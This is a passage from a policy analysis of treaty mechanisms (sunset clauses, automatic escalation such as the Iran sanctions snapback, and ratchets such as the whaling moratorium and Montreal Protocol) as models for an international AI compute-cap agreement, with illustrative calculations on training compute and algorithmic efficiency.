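- work toward a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, in a resolution that the United States, Russia and Britain sponsored to bring the Arab states along

The nuclear test ban is still not in force, talks on a fissile-material treaty remain blocked, and the Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction does not exist. Three of the review conferences held since the Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995 ended without an agreed final document, in 2005, 2015 and 2022. States without nuclear weapons can still protest at these meetings, but they can no longer threaten to let the treaty expire. They gave up that threat in exchange for promises that nobody could enforce.

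For an AI treaty, the lesson is mostly that a government should ask for delivery of any concessions before it votes on extension. A government that dislikes a permanent cap could accept one that comes up for extension at a later conference, and use that conference to demand something, such as access to advanced chips or a share in the benefits of AI. The 1995 rule also protected the limits better than New START's did, because a deadlock could delay the decision on extension but could not easily end the treaty.

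### Ending restrictions and ending talks

The treaties above put end dates on restrictions. If the parties don't renew a treaty, everyone is free to do what it prohibited. In the invented roadmap, if a compute cap expired on 1 January 2035, companies could train models of any size from that day. Romer and Rosenthal's model implies that cautious governments would probably accept a looser cap to avoid that.

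A sunset clause on talks, unlike one on restrictions, puts pressure on the state that is delaying. Suppose the five states agree that their talks end on 1 January 2030 unless the notification phase has begun. No restriction lapses on that date, because the talks impose none. The state that has been objecting to the definition of "accident" can no longer get more time by asking for another meeting, so it must accept notification or let the talks end.

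Negotiators finished the text of the test-ban treaty by the date set in the 1995 package, while the fissile material treaty, which was promised without a date, still doesn't exist. The deadline can't explain all of this difference, since test-ban negotiations were already under way in 1995 and Pakistan had strong reasons to block the fissile material treaty. But a government that wanted to drag out the test-ban talks at least had to do so against a deadline that every NPT member had endorsed.

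Negotiations with a deadline can also end without an agreement. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention wanted to finish an inspection protocol before their review conference in late 2001, but the United States rejected the draft that July and the negotiations collapsed.

A sunset clause on talks helps only if the reluctant state would lose something when the talks ended. The fifth state might value the accident channel, or fear that the others would tighten export controls once they had no talks to protect. If neither is true, it will let the talks expire. The other four may not hold to the deadline either, because the fifth state will offer another year of talks and they may prefer that to nothing. Everyone will expect them to accept, so the deadline will have little effect unless the four have said publicly what they will do instead of extending the talks.

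Ending everything on the same date would also be a mistake. The five states could set an end date for the negotiations over notification and compute caps but not for the accident channel.

### Do sunsets make states readier to sign?

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, models states that expect to gain from cooperation but do not know how the gains will be divided. A limited term lets them try the agreement, learn who benefits and then renegotiate. The harder it is to separate the agreement's effects from other influences, the longer the trial should be. Her example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which had an initial term of 25 years and became permanent once members knew how it worked.

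Barbara Koremenos built a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), she reports that agreements were more likely to have a limited duration when states were more uncertain about the outcome. Governments are extremely uncertain about the effects of AI, so this evidence suggests that many would want an AI agreement to have an end date.

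Her data support the claim only indirectly, because the sample includes agreements that states concluded but not negotiations that failed. It can show that uncertain states choose limited terms, but not how many would have refused to sign without them. The NPT's history is better evidence on that point because reluctant states asked for the change, though it is a single case.

A simple calculation shows the logic of a sunset clause and its drawback. Two governments are considering a compute cap. Each thinks it has a 60 percent chance of gaining 4 points a year from the cap and a 40 percent chance of losing 6. On average, a permanent cap is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0 to each government, so neither has a reason to sign. Now suppose that after five years each learns whether it gains or loses, that the two results are independent, and that each government then acts in its own interest.

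| Rule after five years | Chance that the cap continues | Average yearly gain to each government |
|---|---|---|
| The cap is permanent | 100% | 0 |
| It ends unless both renew, or if either objects | 36% | 1.44 |
| It ends only if both object | 84% | 0.96 |

If each government can veto renewal, signing is attractive, but the cap ends nearly two times in three. If ending the cap takes two objections, signing is still worthwhile and the cap usually lasts. New START's rule and the Arctic rule share a row because they differ only when a government fails to act or does not want others to see it acting. That was the situation in early 2026, when American silence let New START expire. Under the Arctic rule, the same silence would have extended the treaty.

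The numbers are invented, and rivals' interests depend on each other. A cap may help the country that is behind because it holds back the leader. If so, exactly one of them always wants out, so the cap always ends if either can end it and never ends if both must object. A leader that foresees this would refuse to sign if ending the cap required both countries to object.

### Preparing for the date

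The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 supports Finke's objection that an end date gives people time to prepare for the expiry. The treaty could not end before the close of 1936, and any party could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Two months earlier, its navy had asked its designers for a battleship with guns of about 18 inches, above the treaty's limit of 16. Shipbuilders began work on the first of these ships, the *Yamato*, in November 1937, less than a year after the limits lapsed.

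New START's record is more mixed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the United States and Russia both planned their force modernisation assuming that neither would exceed the treaty's limits, which suggests they were not racing to prepare for its expiry. But they had less need to prepare, because the treaty let each keep a reserve of warheads in storage. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimates that the two countries could deploy hundreds more warheads within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* reports that the US Navy sealed four of the 24 missile tubes on its Ohio-class submarines to comply with the treaty, and that the submarines' missiles often carried fewer warheads than they could hold.

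AI companies would build up a reserve of the same kind without trying to, because they would keep buying chips under a cap on training in order to run models for customers. If the largest training run they could afford grew fourfold each year, after five years it would be about 1,000 times its original size (4^5 = 1,024). Companies could also perfect training methods on smaller models. When the cap ended, the jump to the next model might be far larger than any regulators had seen, and regulators would have no experience with the sizes in between.

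Finke suggests that states might have to amend the limits to cover such preparations, and concedes that this would make the agreement harder to enforce. An inspector can order a company to stop a training run, but can't easily determine whether it bought a chip to serve customers this year or to train a model after the cap ends. Alternatively, negotiators could end the cap gradually, for example by raising it tenfold every two years after the end date, much as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set different end dates for different restrictions. Companies would still prepare, but institutes could test each larger generation of models before the next one was legal.

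## Automatic escalation: stricter rules when a deadline is missed

Under automatic escalation, stricter rules take effect when a deadline is missed, without a new agreement between the parties. In some versions, a complaint by one party starts the process instead of a date. A sunset clause, by contrast, ends a restriction or a round of talks when the deadline is missed.

In the invented roadmap, the fifth state could block the notification phase for years because it lost nothing by waiting. Suppose the five states had agreed at the start that a low compute cap would apply from 1 January 2030 unless they had settled by then how to verify compliance. Each month of argument about the word "accident" would then have brought the fifth state closer to a cap it disliked.

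### Penalty defaults

Contract law has a similar idea. Contracts rarely cover everything, and courts fill the gaps with default rules. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the law and economics scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that the best default is sometimes one the parties would not want, whereas earlier scholars had advised courts to choose the term most parties would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner called the unwanted kind a penalty default. A party that dislikes it has a reason to write its own term, and doing so gives information to the other party or the court.

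One example comes from American sales law. If a contract does not specify a price, a court will apply a reasonable one. If it does not specify a quantity, the court will usually refuse to enforce it, which amounts to a quantity of zero. Buyers and sellers don't want that result, so they write the quantity down, which costs them far less than it would cost a court to work it out later.

Another is the English case of *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A mill stood idle because a carrier was late in delivering its broken crankshaft for replacement. The court did not make the carrier pay for the lost profits, since the carrier could not have known about them. This rule means a customer with an unusual amount at stake must tell the carrier beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care and charge more. A government in AI talks may also have private information, such as how much it expects to gain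 from delay. If the fallback is harsh, that government has to ask for a later deadline or a higher cap before it signs, and the others learn from the request.

A penalty default works only if the parties dislike it. Whoever sets it must know what each party wants, because a party that prefers the penalty to any likely agreement will wait for it. Parties also leave some gaps on purpose, after trying and failing to agree, and a harsh default could then make them lose the part of the deal they had settled.

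Automatic penalties are harder to enforce in treaties than in contracts, because a court applies the default in a contract dispute, while governments have to carry out a treaty penalty themselves, often against their own companies. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on who can start or stop the mechanism.

### The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran

In the nuclear deal of 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions through Resolution 2231. The Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke its commitments. An ordinary vote to do so would probably have met a Russian or Chinese veto, so the drafters made the Council vote on keeping the sanctions lifted instead. The procedure, known as snapback, has four steps:

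1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. If no Council member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council has 30 days from the notification to adopt it.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, the old sanctions apply again.

The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains that a permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto the resolution that would keep them lifted. Russia and China can also veto it, but doing so would only help restore the sanctions.

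The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and gave it a fixed right to start the procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) reports that the remaining powers in the deal and the Council's president denied this. The United States declared the sanctions restored on 19 September. The UN Secretary-General wrote the same day that the position was uncertain, and the UN did not treat the sanctions as back in force.

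France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, started the procedure on 28 August 2025. The power to restore sanctions would have expired with Resolution 2231 on 18 October. The three countries offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but Iran did not do enough to satisfy them. On 19 September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

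Russia and China reject the result. At a Council meeting in March 2026, the Russian representative argued that the Europeans had lost the right to start snapback by violating the deal themselves (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*). Another objection, made in a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated, is that a state must first refer its complaint to the other participants in the deal. The Europeans answer that they activated the deal's dispute process in January 2020. No court or committee has the power to settle the argument, so Russia and China treat the sanctions as lifted for good while Britain says they bind every UN member.

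Russia and China could not block the return of UN sanctions on Iran, but they can block votes needed to enforce them. The committee that the old resolutions set up to oversee the sanctions cannot work because its members have not agreed on a chair. Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts that would report violations, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026). On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although eleven Council members voted for it. One alternative is a monitoring team outside the Council that would include Britain, France, Germany and the United States, according to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). A similar team took over when a Russian veto ended expert monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

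The threat of snapback did not keep the deal together. International inspectors found that Iran kept to the main limits until the United States left in 2018, and Iran began to exceed them the following year. Snapback could punish only Iran, so it gave the United States no reason to stay. Iran did not resume compliance after the sanctions returned. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*. Iran's continued noncompliance is weak evidence about what sanctions can do, because Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and a longer war followed in 2026.

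### The two-year rule for seabed mining

Missed deadlines can also loosen restrictions. The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, has issued exploration contracts but has never agreed on rules for commercial mining. States that wanted mining feared that opponents would draw out the negotiations, and the text in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) protects them against this.

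A state whose company intends to apply for a mining permit can ask the Authority's Council to adopt the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "none the less consider and provisionally approve" the application, based on general principles and any provisional rules.

The voting rules also favour the applicant. If the Authority's expert commission recommends approval, the Council can refuse only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of its chambers. The chambers are groups of members with shared interests, such as large importers of the minerals. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the application counts as approved.

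The deadline puts pressure on states that want to postpone mining. An AI treaty that began with a halt could contain a similar rule. If the parties had not agreed on safety standards within two years of a request, they would have to consider applications to train larger models, using general principles instead.

Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, made the request in June 2021. The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without rules. Twelve days later the Council of the International Seabed Authority (2023) repeated that commercial mining should not take place without them, but put off deciding what it would do if it received an application. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) reported that members disagreed about the legal basis for the rule and that Nauru promised not to sponsor an application before the meeting ended.

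The Council then aimed to finish in 2025 and missed that date too. In March 2026 the Authority's secretary-general said she wanted the rules by the end of the year, partly in reaction to American plans to mine without the Authority, according to Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law*. The annual session ended in July with no agreement. Forty-six countries now want a pause or moratorium, up from 21 in July 2023, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

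The obligation to consider an application has never applied, because it requires both a missed deadline and a pending application, and nobody had applied by the July 2026 session. The Metals Company is instead seeking a permit from the United States, which never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes this route. A US agency revised its permit rules on 21 January 2026, and the company's American subsidiary applied the next day to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, partly in areas its other subsidiaries explore under contracts with the Authority. The company expects the permitting process to end by early 2027.

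The two-year rule probably sped up the drafting, since the Council met more often after Nauru's request. But members who opposed mining could still refuse to finish, because they doubted that the Council would have to approve anything. The company found a government outside the system that would act faster. An AI developer might do the same if one country with enough chips stayed out of a treaty.

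### The budget cuts of 2013

In 2011 Republicans in the US Congress refused to raise the legal limit on federal borrowing unless the government also cut its deficit. The Budget Control Act, passed that August, raised the limit and gave a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats until late November to propose savings. If Congress did not enact ten-year savings of at least $1.2 trillion by 15 January 2012, automatic cuts of about that size would begin in January 2013. Half would fall on defence, which Republicans wanted to protect, and half on domestic programmes that Democrats wanted to protect. The cuts were meant to be painful enough to make both parties compromise.

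The committee gave up in November 2011. In a presidential debate in October 2012, Barack Obama said of the cuts, "It will not happen." Congress postponed them by two months, and on 1 March 2013 Obama had to order cuts of $85 billion for the rest of the fiscal year.

The penalty failed because each party disliked the other's terms more than the penalty. A deal would have required Republicans to accept tax increases and Democrats to accept larger cuts to pensions and health care. Congress had also protected some of what Democrats cared about most by exempting Social Security pensions and limiting the cut to Medicare, the health programme for older people, to 2 per cent. Because Congress could cancel the cuts at any time before they began, members of each party could hope that the other would give way later, which made it easier to refuse a deal in 2011.

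Once the cuts began, Congress removed the parts that drew the most complaints. Air traffic controllers had to take unpaid leave in April 2013, flights ran late, and within a week Congress let the aviation agency move money to end the delays. Most other programmes got no such help. A budget deal in December 2013 eased the limits for two years, and later deals eased them again.

But the automatic cuts did lower spending while they lasted. If the threat of a penalty fails, the penalty becomes policy, so negotiators should choose one they could accept for years. The drafters in 2011 chose equal cuts to almost every programme, regardless of merit, because they did not expect the cuts to take effect.

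### The European Union drops a trigger

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies can show that they comply by following technical standards, which European standards bodies write with help from industry. Those bodies missed their April 2025 deadline, but the requirements for most high-risk systems were still to apply from 2 August 2026, so companies would have had to meet them without the standards.

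In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would link the two dates. Once the Commission found that standards or other guidance were adequate, companies with stand-alone systems would have six months to comply, and makers of regulated products that contain AI, such as medical devices, would have twelve. Even if the Commission never made this finding, the duties would apply no later than the long-stop dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

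The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, removed the trigger and kept the two long-stop dates as fixed dates. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would otherwise have begun.

Legislators said they chose fixed dates for predictability and legal certainty. Under the Commission's plan, a company selling recruitment software would have learned its deadline only six months in advance, and regulators could not have planned either. Companies and governments might also have disputed whether the guidance was adequate.

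The trigger would have brought little benefit to offset this uncertainty. If the Commission had found the standards ready at the end of 2026, stand-alone systems would have had to comply from mid-2027, about five months before the long-stop date. Legislators stressed certainty, but incentives probably mattered too. Companies that help to write the standards would have had a reason to work slowly, because each month of delay could have postponed their own duties. Fixed dates act as a mild penalty default on the industry, because if the standards are unfinished, companies must still comply but lack the easiest way to show that they do.

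Fixed dates are weak because legislators can change them. The EU postponed its fixed date of August 2026 by 16 months when the standards were late. A treaty can make postponement harder by requiring several governments to consent, but each government would still have to enforce the treaty at home.

| Mechanism | Who can start it | Who can stop it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapback of UN sanctions on Iran | Any state in the nuclear deal, by complaint | The Security Council, if it adopts a resolution that no permanent member vetoes | The sanctions returned in September 2025, and Russia and China block their enforcement |
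| Two-year rule for seabed mining | A state whose company plans to mine | The Council, by finishing the rules in time or by a large majority against an application | The deadline passed in 2023, and no company had applied by July 2026 |
| US budget cuts | Nobody, since they followed from the lack of a savings plan | Congress and the president, by passing a law | The cuts began in March 2013, and Congress eased them from that December |
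| EU high-risk duties, as first proposed | The Commission, by finding the standards ready, or else the long-stop date | The Parliament and the Council, by passing a law | Legislators dropped the trigger and kept the dates |

### A provisional compute cap

Suppose the five states of the invented roadmap start notifying one another of large training runs as soon as they sign. They also promise to adopt, by 1 January 2030, a verification protocol that sets out who may inspect what. Once they adopt it, the planned cap of 10^27 FLOP takes effect. If they miss the date, each state must forbid any run above 10^26 FLOP on its territory until the protocol is ready.

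A register of adopted documents would show whether the protocol exists. Nobody would have to show that a model is dangerous, whereas the institutes must do so before a pause under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. A provisional cap would also limit the harm from a long stall, because companies could not scale up freely while officials argued.

A simple calculation shows when the threat would work. Suppose a government with a strong AI industry counts an unlimited race as 0, the planned cap as a loss of 3 points and the provisional cap as a loss of 10. If it thinks the provisional cap will really take effect with probability q, and that nothing will happen otherwise, blocking the protocol costs it 10q on average. It should agree to the protocol if

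10q > 3, or q > 0.3

So the government must believe there is at least a 30 per cent chance that the others will go through with the cap. If the provisional cap were low enough to mean a loss of 30 points, a 10 per cent chance would be enough. But governments are less likely to carry out a harsher penalty, as the American cuts showed, so a lower cap might reduce q by more than it reduces the required chance.

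Now suppose the fifth state's companies are behind. The state loses 1 point under the planned cap, with its inspections, but gains 2 points under the provisional cap, which holds back the leaders. It therefore benefits from blocking the protocol and waiting for 2030. A provisional cap alone would put pressure on the leading states but reward a trailing state like the fifth, which is causing the delay in the invented roadmap.

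The five states would need a penalty that the fifth state also dislikes. For example, the states that make advanced chips could stop exporting them to any party that had not accepted the draft protocol by the deadline. This could fail, as the 2011 split between defence and domestic cuts did, if the drafters misjudged what the fifth state minds losing. The fifth state would also want protection against a protocol written only to suit the others, so the drafters might let an independent panel certify that the draft meets terms all five had accepted beforehand.

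### What the cap would need in order to work

The cap would begin because the states had not agreed on how to verify it, so they would need cruder checks that did not depend on the protocol. Companies could report to their own governments, which already receive notice of runs above 10^26 FLOP, and cloud and chip suppliers could report large customers. Governments would also watch one another's data centres.

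An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run, so it completes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. By this rough estimate, a run of 10^27 FLOP in that time would take about 320,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw some 450 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces, and such a site is hard to hide. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need a tenth of the chips and power, and would be much easier to hide among ordinary data centres. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the power needed for each run will fall.

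The more painful provisional cap is therefore also harder for other states to check. Drafters might do better to set the cap at the planned level of 10^27 FLOP and use a different penalty, such as a ban on building new data centres above a certain size. Construction is visible by satellite. The ban would also hold back ordinary AI services, which is part of what would make it unwelcome.

The Iran case suggests that the parties should set up the administration when they sign. If the cap needs a committee, the treaty should include a rule for appointing its chair when members disagree, such as rotation. The experts' standing contracts and the budget should already be in place. Otherwise a state that could not prevent the cap could still keep anyone from finding out whether companies obeyed it. The treaty should also name the parties and specify what happens to a party's rights if it leaves,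 since the American claim of 2020 depended on whether a state that had left still counted as a participant.

Governments also need domestic legal authority over their companies. Each could write the cap into national law when it ratifies the treaty, with the same starting date, so that no parliament would have to vote in late 2029. A later parliament could repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly. The law should also cover companies' training runs abroad, or developers could move to a country outside the treaty, much as The Metals Company turned to Washington.

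A rule against any postponement would be too rigid. If the protocol were nearly finished in December 2029, the states would probably agree informally to ignore the deadline, which would make the next one less credible. They could instead allow one three-month extension if four of the five agreed. The rule has to prevent a single state from postponing the cap and prevent repeated extensions. The parties would also need a notice period long enough to make it hard to leave just before the deadline. With the four months that Finke recommends, a state could give notice in August 2029 and be out before the cap began.

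Some states would refuse to sign on these terms, but drafters could soften the terms by escalating in steps. From 1 January 2030, companies would have to wait 60 days between giving notice of a training run above 10^26 FLOP and starting it. If there were still no protocol on 1 July, the wait would increase to 180 days. The cap would follow a year after the original deadline. A waiting period costs a company much less than a ban, so governments are more likely to enforce it. If one government let its companies start early, the others would find out months before they had to rely on that government to enforce a cap.

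## Ratchets: limits that stay or tighten unless parties agree otherwise

Unlike automatic escalation, a ratchet needs no missed deadline or complaint. Its limits stay or tighten by themselves, and governments that want looser limits have to win agreement for them. Ratchets take three forms:

- A limit persists until a supermajority votes to lift it, as with the ban on commercial whaling.
- A limit falls on a schedule, as with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
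- Each party promises that its next pledge will exceed its last, as in the Paris Agreement on climate change.

The central Arctic fisheries agreement resembles the first form because it renews itself, but a single objection can end it.

### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission, created by a 1946 convention, gives each member government one vote and sets catch limits in a schedule attached to the convention. Article III, reproduced in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946), requires the approval of three-quarters of the members voting to change the schedule. In 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985/86 season. The ban needed 24 of the 32 votes cast for or against.

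The whaling ban, paragraph 10(e) of the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2018), sets catch limits at zero for the 1986 season "and thereafter". The Commission had to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and consider other limits by 1990 at the latest. Its members did not have to adopt new limits, so the limits stayed at zero whatever the scientists found.

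The assessments continued past 1990. The Commission's scientists developed a cautious method for calculating catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure, and the Commission accepted it in 1994. But members refused to use it until they had agreed on rules for inspection and enforcement, and those talks deadlocked in 2006. Some governments had come to oppose commercial whaling on any terms, so no finding about whale numbers would have changed their votes.

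The whaling states saw early that they could not win a vote to end the ban, so in 1993 they asked for exceptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Whaling Nations Try to Chip Away at International Commission Ban*. Japan wanted an interim quota of 50 minke whales for its coastal communities, and the International Whaling Commission (2000) recorded another refusal in its annual report. In September 2018 Japan proposed a return to commercial catches and lost by 41 votes to 27. With 68 members voting, the proposal needed 51 votes, so any 18 governments could have kept the ban in place.

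### Ways around the ban

The ban persisted, but it did not bind every whaling state. Under Article V of the convention, a government that objects to a new limit within a set period, initially 90 days, is exempt from it until it withdraws the objection. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Japan withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, according to Statista's *Whaling No End in Sight*. Norway and Russia never withdrew theirs.

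No country hunted under an objection from 1988 to 1992. Norway resumed in 1993, catching 157 whales, and its catch reached 736 in 2014. Members of the International Whaling Commission complained in *Resolution 1998-1* (1998) that Norway had raised its quota again after three appeals to stop. They could do little else because Norway was within its rights.

Under Article VIII, any government can also avoid the convention's limits by issuing permits to kill whales for scientific research. Japan began using such permits in the Antarctic in the 1987/88 season, just after it dropped its objection to the ban on hunting there. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not meet the test for scientific research. Japan skipped one season, then returned with a new programme that killed about 335 whales a year.

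Iceland left the convention in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept paragraph 10(e). Under the reservation, Iceland would not allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while the talks on inspection and enforcement were making progress. If members completed the rules but did not lift the ban within a reasonable time, Iceland would be free to hunt. Eighteen governments objected to the reservation, but Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

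The catches in the Commission's list, *Total catches since 1986*, add up to about 25,600 whales under objections, 18,500 under research permits and 1,300 under Iceland's reservation up to 2018. The objection total includes about 11,600 that Japan and the Soviet Union took in the first two years, before they stopped hunting under objection.

Japan eventually left the convention under Article XI, which lets a member withdraw on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January. Japan announced its decision on 26 December 2018, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Agriculture, Fisheries and Forest* (2018) explains the reasons. The convention was meant both to conserve whales and to develop the whaling industry, and Japan had taken part in talks for over 30 years in the hope of sustainable commercial whaling. Japan resumed commercial whaling in its own waters on 1 July 2019 and stopped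 hunting in the Antarctic. It now sets its own catch limits, using the method that the Commission accepted but never applied. It added limits for fin whales in 2024, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Whaling Affairs*.

The moratorium has lasted four decades, through changes of government in every member state, and most whaling nations have stopped. A compute cap with a three-quarters rule could probably stay formally in force as long. An AI treaty could hardly allow a right to object, however, because the governments most likely to use it would be those with the strongest AI companies. If either the United States or China opted out, the cap would lose most of its value. But without the right to object, Norway might have left the whaling convention in the 1980s.

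Japan's case shows that a country may leave an agreement if some members will never accept that the condition for lifting a limit has been met. Japan stayed for three decades before leaving, but a government that is losing an AI race would be unlikely to wait that long.

### The ozone treaties

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on emissions. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely each spring. In September 1987, before researchers had firmly established the cause, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. It covered the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans, and a group of fire-fighting chemicals.

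Under the original Montreal Protocol, industrial countries would freeze their CFC consumption at 1986 levels from mid-1989, cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and cut it by half from mid-1998. The last cut would apply unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, voted against it. A government could not block that cut by stalling, because it would still take effect if the parties deadlocked.

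The parties can also tighten the schedule. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, and the parties can then adjust the cuts for any chemical already on the list. They must try to reach consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, and since a 1990 amendment that majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The adjustment takes effect six months after official notice and binds every party, including those that voted against it. No party can exempt itself by objecting, the way Norway did. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

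The parties to the Montreal Protocol were quick to use its adjustment procedure. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of the main CFCs in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They have reached these decisions by consensus, without resorting to the two-thirds vote that the treaty allows. The possibility of a vote probably helped, since a government that held out for a weaker schedule risked being outvoted and winning no concessions.

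The treaty gave states that might have stayed out two reasons to join. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay the cuts by ten years, and from 1990 a fund paid their extra costs. Parties also had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, though a non-party that could show it met the same limits was exempt. Every UN member state eventually joined.

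The trade bans were probably not enough on their own. China and India joined only in 1991 and 1992, after the industrial countries had agreed to the fund. The cuts were also easier to accept than a compute cap would be, because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and the largest could sell the substitutes.

An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, since a few countries control the supply of advanced chips. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would deny chips to countries that don't join. The grace period is harder to copy. A developing country that kept using CFCs for ten years added a little to a problem that everyone else was reducing, but a state with ten extra years to train models above the cap could build the system that the cap was meant to prevent. Drafters could instead give poorer states money, cheap access to approved models or more time to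 set up inspections.

### Pledges that should progress

The 2015 Paris Agreement applies a ratchet to national climate pledges. Under Article 4, each party must submit a new pledge every five years, and each pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the previous one. Governments write their own pledges, and the parties cannot vote to reject a weak one. A worldwide review every five years is supposed to inform the next round. The compliance committee can offer help and must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way.

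A missed deadline therefore has no legal consequence under the agreement. The latest round of pledges was due in February 2025, but Finke reports that only 57 of the 194 parties (29 per cent) had submitted one by that September. More followed around the climate summit in November.

A new pledge can also be weaker than the old one. In December 2020 Brazil repeated its target of cutting emissions by 43 per cent from 2005 levels by 2030, but it had raised its estimate of 2005 emissions, so the same percentage allowed higher emissions. Brazil corrected the target in 2023, after a change of government, but no procedure in the Paris Agreement had forced it to. The United States has left the agreement twice, most recently in January 2026.

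The agreement's weakness probably helped attract states, since joining committed them to little they had not chosen. UN projections of warming have also fallen since 2015. The pledges may deserve some of the credit, though cheaper solar and wind power would have lowered the projections anyway.

The AI equivalent would be a round of national plans in which each government promises stricter testing or lower limits than last time. Progress would be even harder to judge than in Brazil's case, because these promises, unlike emissions, have no common unit. One government might add a test for biological weapons while dropping one for cyberattacks, and nobody could show that its plan had become weaker.

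### How a fixed cap loosens

A catch limit of zero whales means the same thing in any year, while a compute cap loosens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold each year, a figure they take from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. If that continues, a run at the cap after some years will produce a model that would need a much larger run today:

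equivalent run today = cap × (yearly factor)^(years)

The MIRI draft caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then after five years companies could legally train models that would take 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, or 3^5 = 243 times the cap. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to cut the cap by the same factor, to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

The result depends heavily on the rate. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. In December 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated a saving of about sixfold a year, also with wide uncertainty. At that rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 6^5, or 7,776, over five years.

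| Yearly saving | What a run at a 10^24 cap matches after five years, in today's FLOP | Cap that would hold capability constant | Time for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to reach that lower cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold, the slow end of Ho and colleagues' range | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^22 | About 5 weeks |
| Threefold | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^21 | About 3 days |
| Sixfold | 7.8 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^20 | About 2 hours |

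The figures in the last column are scaled from Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s could complete 10^22 FLOP in about a week. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

The calculation may overstate the loosening, because researchers test new methods on large training runs, and a cap would leave them with fewer. Some savings might also work only at scales that the cap forbids. On the other hand, the training figures leave out much of what companies gain after training, for example by letting a model work longer on each problem. Progress is also uneven. According to Scher and colleagues, the transformer design behind today's language models alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, roughly two years of average progress.

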